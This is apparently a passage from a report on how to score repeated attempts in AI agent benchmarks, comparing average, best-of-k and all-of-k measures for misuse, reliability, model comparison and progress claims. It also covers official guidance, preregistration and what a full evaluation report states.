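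Best-of-ten is better than the average for judging whether an agent could be misused, but it is too weak by itself, since an agent that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. The evaluator should start from how many attempts a malicious user could make. Suppose a developer wants to show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success on some task. The success rate on one attempt then has to be below about 0.1%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 2,800 attempts, all of them failures.

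Few evaluators can do this for long tasks. They can still report best-of-k for the attempts they made, give the upper limit on the success rate, and add evidence from transcripts and partial progress. A score of zero alone includes none of that evidence and doesn't show whether the model refused, so the network's advice to state whether the model's safeguards were switched on is especially important for claims of this kind.

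False passes matter less in tests for dangerous capabilities than in other tests. They make the agent look more dangerous than it is, but a developer can correct this by reading the few transcripts involved. Test faults that make the agent fail are more serious because they support the conclusion the developer may be hoping for, that the agent is safe.

### Comparing models

Vidgen and colleagues rank models by average score because it measures something clearly defined about a single run. They also give no credit for partly finished work, because the professionals who wrote the criteria included only what the task requires.

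The average also usually needs fewer attempts to tell two models apart. In *Don't Pass@𝑘* (2025), Hariri and colleagues add that evaluators normally estimate the uncertainty of pass@k by bootstrapping (resampling their own data many times), which is unreliable with few attempts. An error bar on a best-of-ten score from exactly ten attempts per task is therefore somewhat suspect.

Models with the same average score can differ in how consistently they pass tasks. In APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 18.4%. Gemini passed 37.3% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, against 34.0% for Opus, but Opus passed 8.8% in all eight, against 6.5% for Gemini. Someone who can check the results and retry might slightly prefer Gemini, and someone who can't might prefer Opus. Neither difference is large, at about 16 and 11 tasks out of 480.

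Vidgen and colleagues support treating best-of-eight as a ceiling by reporting that an eighth attempt raised no agent's score by more than one percentage point. But if one more attempt can add up to a point, eight more could add several, so the ceiling is probably somewhat higher than the best-of-eight score. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that best-of-k describes the model as it is now, and neither predicts nor bounds what it could do after further training.

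Anyone comparing models must also decide whether to allow them equal attempts or equal spending, since the two can favor different models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score in APEX-Agents, one point above GPT-5.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also used nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

### Tracking progress

As models improve, best-of-ten reaches its ceiling long before the average does. Suppose the success rate on a task rises from 30% to 90% over several models. The average rises by 60 points, while best-of-ten rises only from 97% to almost 100%. A reader who saw only best-of-ten would conclude that little had changed, although the agent's failure rate had fallen from 70% of attempts to 10%.

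Best-of-ten shows progress most clearly when agents rarely succeed. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% adds four points to the average and about 30 to best-of-ten. Once agents succeed on most attempts, progress is clearest in all-of-ten, which rises from 35% to 90% as the success rate goes from 90% to 99%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a highest best-of-20 of 93.9% on its 507 business tasks, which leaves future models only about six points to gain. The highest all-of-20 was 47.5%, so that score has much more room to rise.

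The average is the safest choice for a single long series of scores. Whichever measure an evaluator uses, the number of attempts, the limits on each attempt and the pass mark have to stay fixed, or changes in the scores will partly reflect changes in the test.

The table below brings these purposes together.

| Claim | Measure to put first | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can check results and retry could misuse the agent | Best-of-k, with k set by what that person could afford | How rare and costly each success is |
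| The agent would succeed where failures do harm or get noticed | Average, with harmful failures counted separately | Successes that a few unnoticed retries would add |
| A service will work every time | All-of-k, with a lower limit on the success rate | Tasks the agent nearly always passes |
| The agent lacks a dangerous capability | Best-of-k over as many attempts as possible, with an upper limit on the success rate | Near misses, refusals and faults in the setup |
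| One model is better than another | Average, at equal attempts or equal cost, with the uncertainty of the difference | Whether retries would change the order |
| Models are improving | Average, under fixed conditions | Early gains on the hardest tasks and late gains in consistency |

### Reporting all three

People use most published tests for several of these purposes. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend publishing the average, best-of-k and all-of-k scores together, with their uncertainty and enough detail on individual tasks to show where a model got worse.

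Reporting all three measures is worthwhile and takes little extra work once the runs exist, but each measure can put a different model first. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on their headline measure, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest best-of-eight score, at 21.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest all-of-eight score, at 2.6%.

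Two of these claims would rest on only a few tasks. Muse Spark's lead over Fable on best-of-eight is 1.4 points, or about two tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% is about four tasks. Reports therefore have to give uncertainty estimates with the three scores, as Milletarì and Kundu advise, or readers will have more small differences to misread.

The headline measure in *APEX-Accounting* is a fourth option, the share of criteria that an agent's work met, averaged over three attempts. Benchek and colleagues chose it because partial credit separates models that do most of a task from models that fail outright. This makes sense for ranking models when complete successes are so rare, but it is a poor guide to whether a company could use the work. Fable scored 56.4%, yet it completed only a fifth of the tasks even once in eight attempts. Vidgen and colleagues, whose test comes from the same company, Mercor,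 avoided this problem by requiring an agent to meet every criterion.

It is also odd that the headline uses only three of the eight attempts. Benchek and colleagues mention that three attempts take less computing, which matters for models they add later. But they had already run all eight for these nine models, and using every attempt would have made the averages less noisy.

### What official bodies recommend

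Under official guidance so far, evaluators should choose a measure that fits their purpose, but no particular measure is specified. NIST published its draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers automated tests of language models and agents, from setting the objective to reporting the results. NIST describes the practices in the draft as preliminary and voluntary.

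The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July guide partly on this draft. The guide notes that the choice between the mean, pass@k and a majority vote over repeated attempts affects what a test measures. Evaluators should choose the method that reflects the ability they want to measure, document that method, and keep in mind that a pass@k score depends on the number of attempts. The guide does not recommend a specific number of attempts. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

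The institutes have reported plain counts as well as best-of-ten and average scores. AISI reported Claude Mythos Preview's results on its simulated networks as counts, such as three completions in ten attempts. A count like this is probably the best format for a single important task, because readers can work out any of the three measures from it.

### Why ten, and why to choose it in advance

Ten is an arbitrary number of attempts, though it is round and within many evaluators' budgets. Other tests described so far used three, four, five, eight or twenty attempts per task, and the early work on Codex used up to 100. For a task with a 5% success rate, the expected score is 19% on best-of-four, 34% on best-of-eight, 40% on best-of-ten and 64% on best-of-20. Scores based on different numbers of attempts therefore can't go into the same ranking.

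The number of attempts is arbitrary, so an evaluator can also choose it after seeing the results. In *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra had a higher average score than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but a lower best-of-four score. Someone promoting either model could report only the favorable score, and it would be accurate.

Choosing $k$ for each task is worse. Suppose an agent with a 5% success rate passes a task on its third attempt, and the evaluator stops and reports that it passed within three attempts. The published claim looks the same whether the evaluator had fixed the limit at three beforehand, which gives a 14% chance of a pass, or was willing to go on to ten, which gives a 40% chance of reporting some success.

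Repeating a whole test and keeping the better result has a milder effect. On a test of 100 tasks, each with a 10% success rate, choosing the better of two complete runs adds about half a point to the average and 2.7 points to best-of-ten. Best-of-ten rises more because it varies more from run to run. An evaluator who instead counts a task as solved if either run solved it has measured best-of-20.

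Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to run a test again. US AISI and UK AISI ran their full set of tests on o1, found remaining problems with the setup, worked on them using a set of development tasks, and then ran everything again. They described this procedure in their published report, so readers can take it into account.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the evaluator writes down the measure, the number of attempts and the limits before seeing any results, and someone else approves the plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that a draft of the report also be approved before the evaluator sets up access to the model. It also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from the ones they report. As a rough starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for first experiments, with 70–80% of the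 tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

Tests of agents are often small, so that split can leave few tasks for the final score. A test with 40 tasks would have only eight to twelve left. But the guide says absolute numbers matter more than percentages, so an evaluator with few tasks could reasonably tune on far fewer than 70% of them or borrow practice tasks from another test.

### What a full report states

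A reader can judge a score from repeated attempts if the report includes the following:

- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the evaluator chose it in advance
- the limit on each attempt in time, steps, tokens or money, and whether the agent could see it
- what the evaluator reset between attempts, and whether an agent could submit more than one answer in an attempt
- the rule that decides what counts as a pass
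- who or what picked the best attempt, and whether a user would have the same information
- how many attempts crashed or ended early, and how the score treats them
- the number of passes on each task
- the uncertainty of each score, and what it covers.

The pass rule alone can change a score as much as several extra attempts do. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) scored one archived set of submissions to the machine learning competitions in MLE-bench under two pass rules. The score was 34.2% when a submission had to beat the median human competitor and 13.3% when it had to win a gold medal. This 20.9-point gap is larger than the 17 points that GPT-5.2 gained in APEX-Agents when it had eight attempts instead of one.

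On the customer service tasks of *τ-bench*, switching between a check of the final database and a check of the agent's tool calls also moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On short programming problems, different scoring programs changed the result by only 0.6 points. Agents' work is more complicated, so scoring it involves more decisions about what counts as success.

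Evaluators leave out crashed attempts more often than any other item. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular software projects for training and testing models, and none of them showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped such runs without any visible count. If three of ten attempts crash and the evaluator drops them without running replacements, the published best-of-ten score is really a best-of-seven score. For a task with a 5% success rate, that lowers the expected score from 40% to 30%.

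Dropping empty results can also change a comparison. Masters and colleagues looked at two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, that ran the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing on four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded.

Benchek and colleagues state that a failed attempt scores zero if the model caused the failure and doesn't count if something else did. This rule is sensible, but it probably removed a few tasks for some models, since the best-of-eight and all-of-eight percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 160.

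Benchek and colleagues also show why a report should state whether the agent could see its budget. Three of their models scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. The harness showed the remaining tokens at each step, and they think this pushed the models to settle on an answer, while models with no limit kept exploring after they had found their best one.

The number of passes on each task is the most useful item on the list. Readers can use it to compute the average, as well as best-of-k and all-of-k for any $k$ up to the number of attempts, so the evaluator's choice of headline score matters much less. The counts also show changes that cancel out in the total. On the banking support tasks, further training raised Qwen-3.8-27b's average by 14.5 points, but Milletarì and Kundu found that its observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of these drops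 are certainly due to chance, since the model made only 20 attempts at each task, but a bank that relied on one of those 28 tasks would still want to know about the drop.

A report has to state whether its error bars apply to the particular tasks tested or to other tasks of the same kind. NIST AI 800-3 uses results from 22 language models on three sets of questions to illustrate a method based on generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But US AISI and UK AISI warn that their own error bars don't account for how much a different agent design might have changed the results.

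Masters and colleagues go further than a list and propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" containing the full record of every run, the rules that turned the runs into scores, and a statement of what each score left out. Other researchers could then apply a different pass rule or measure without paying for the runs again. Privacy and licences will sometimes prevent evaluators from publishing the full record, in which case the card would state what is missing and why. As Masters and colleagues acknowledge, a card can't stop an evaluator from choosing a flattering measure, but readers can use it to work out other measures.
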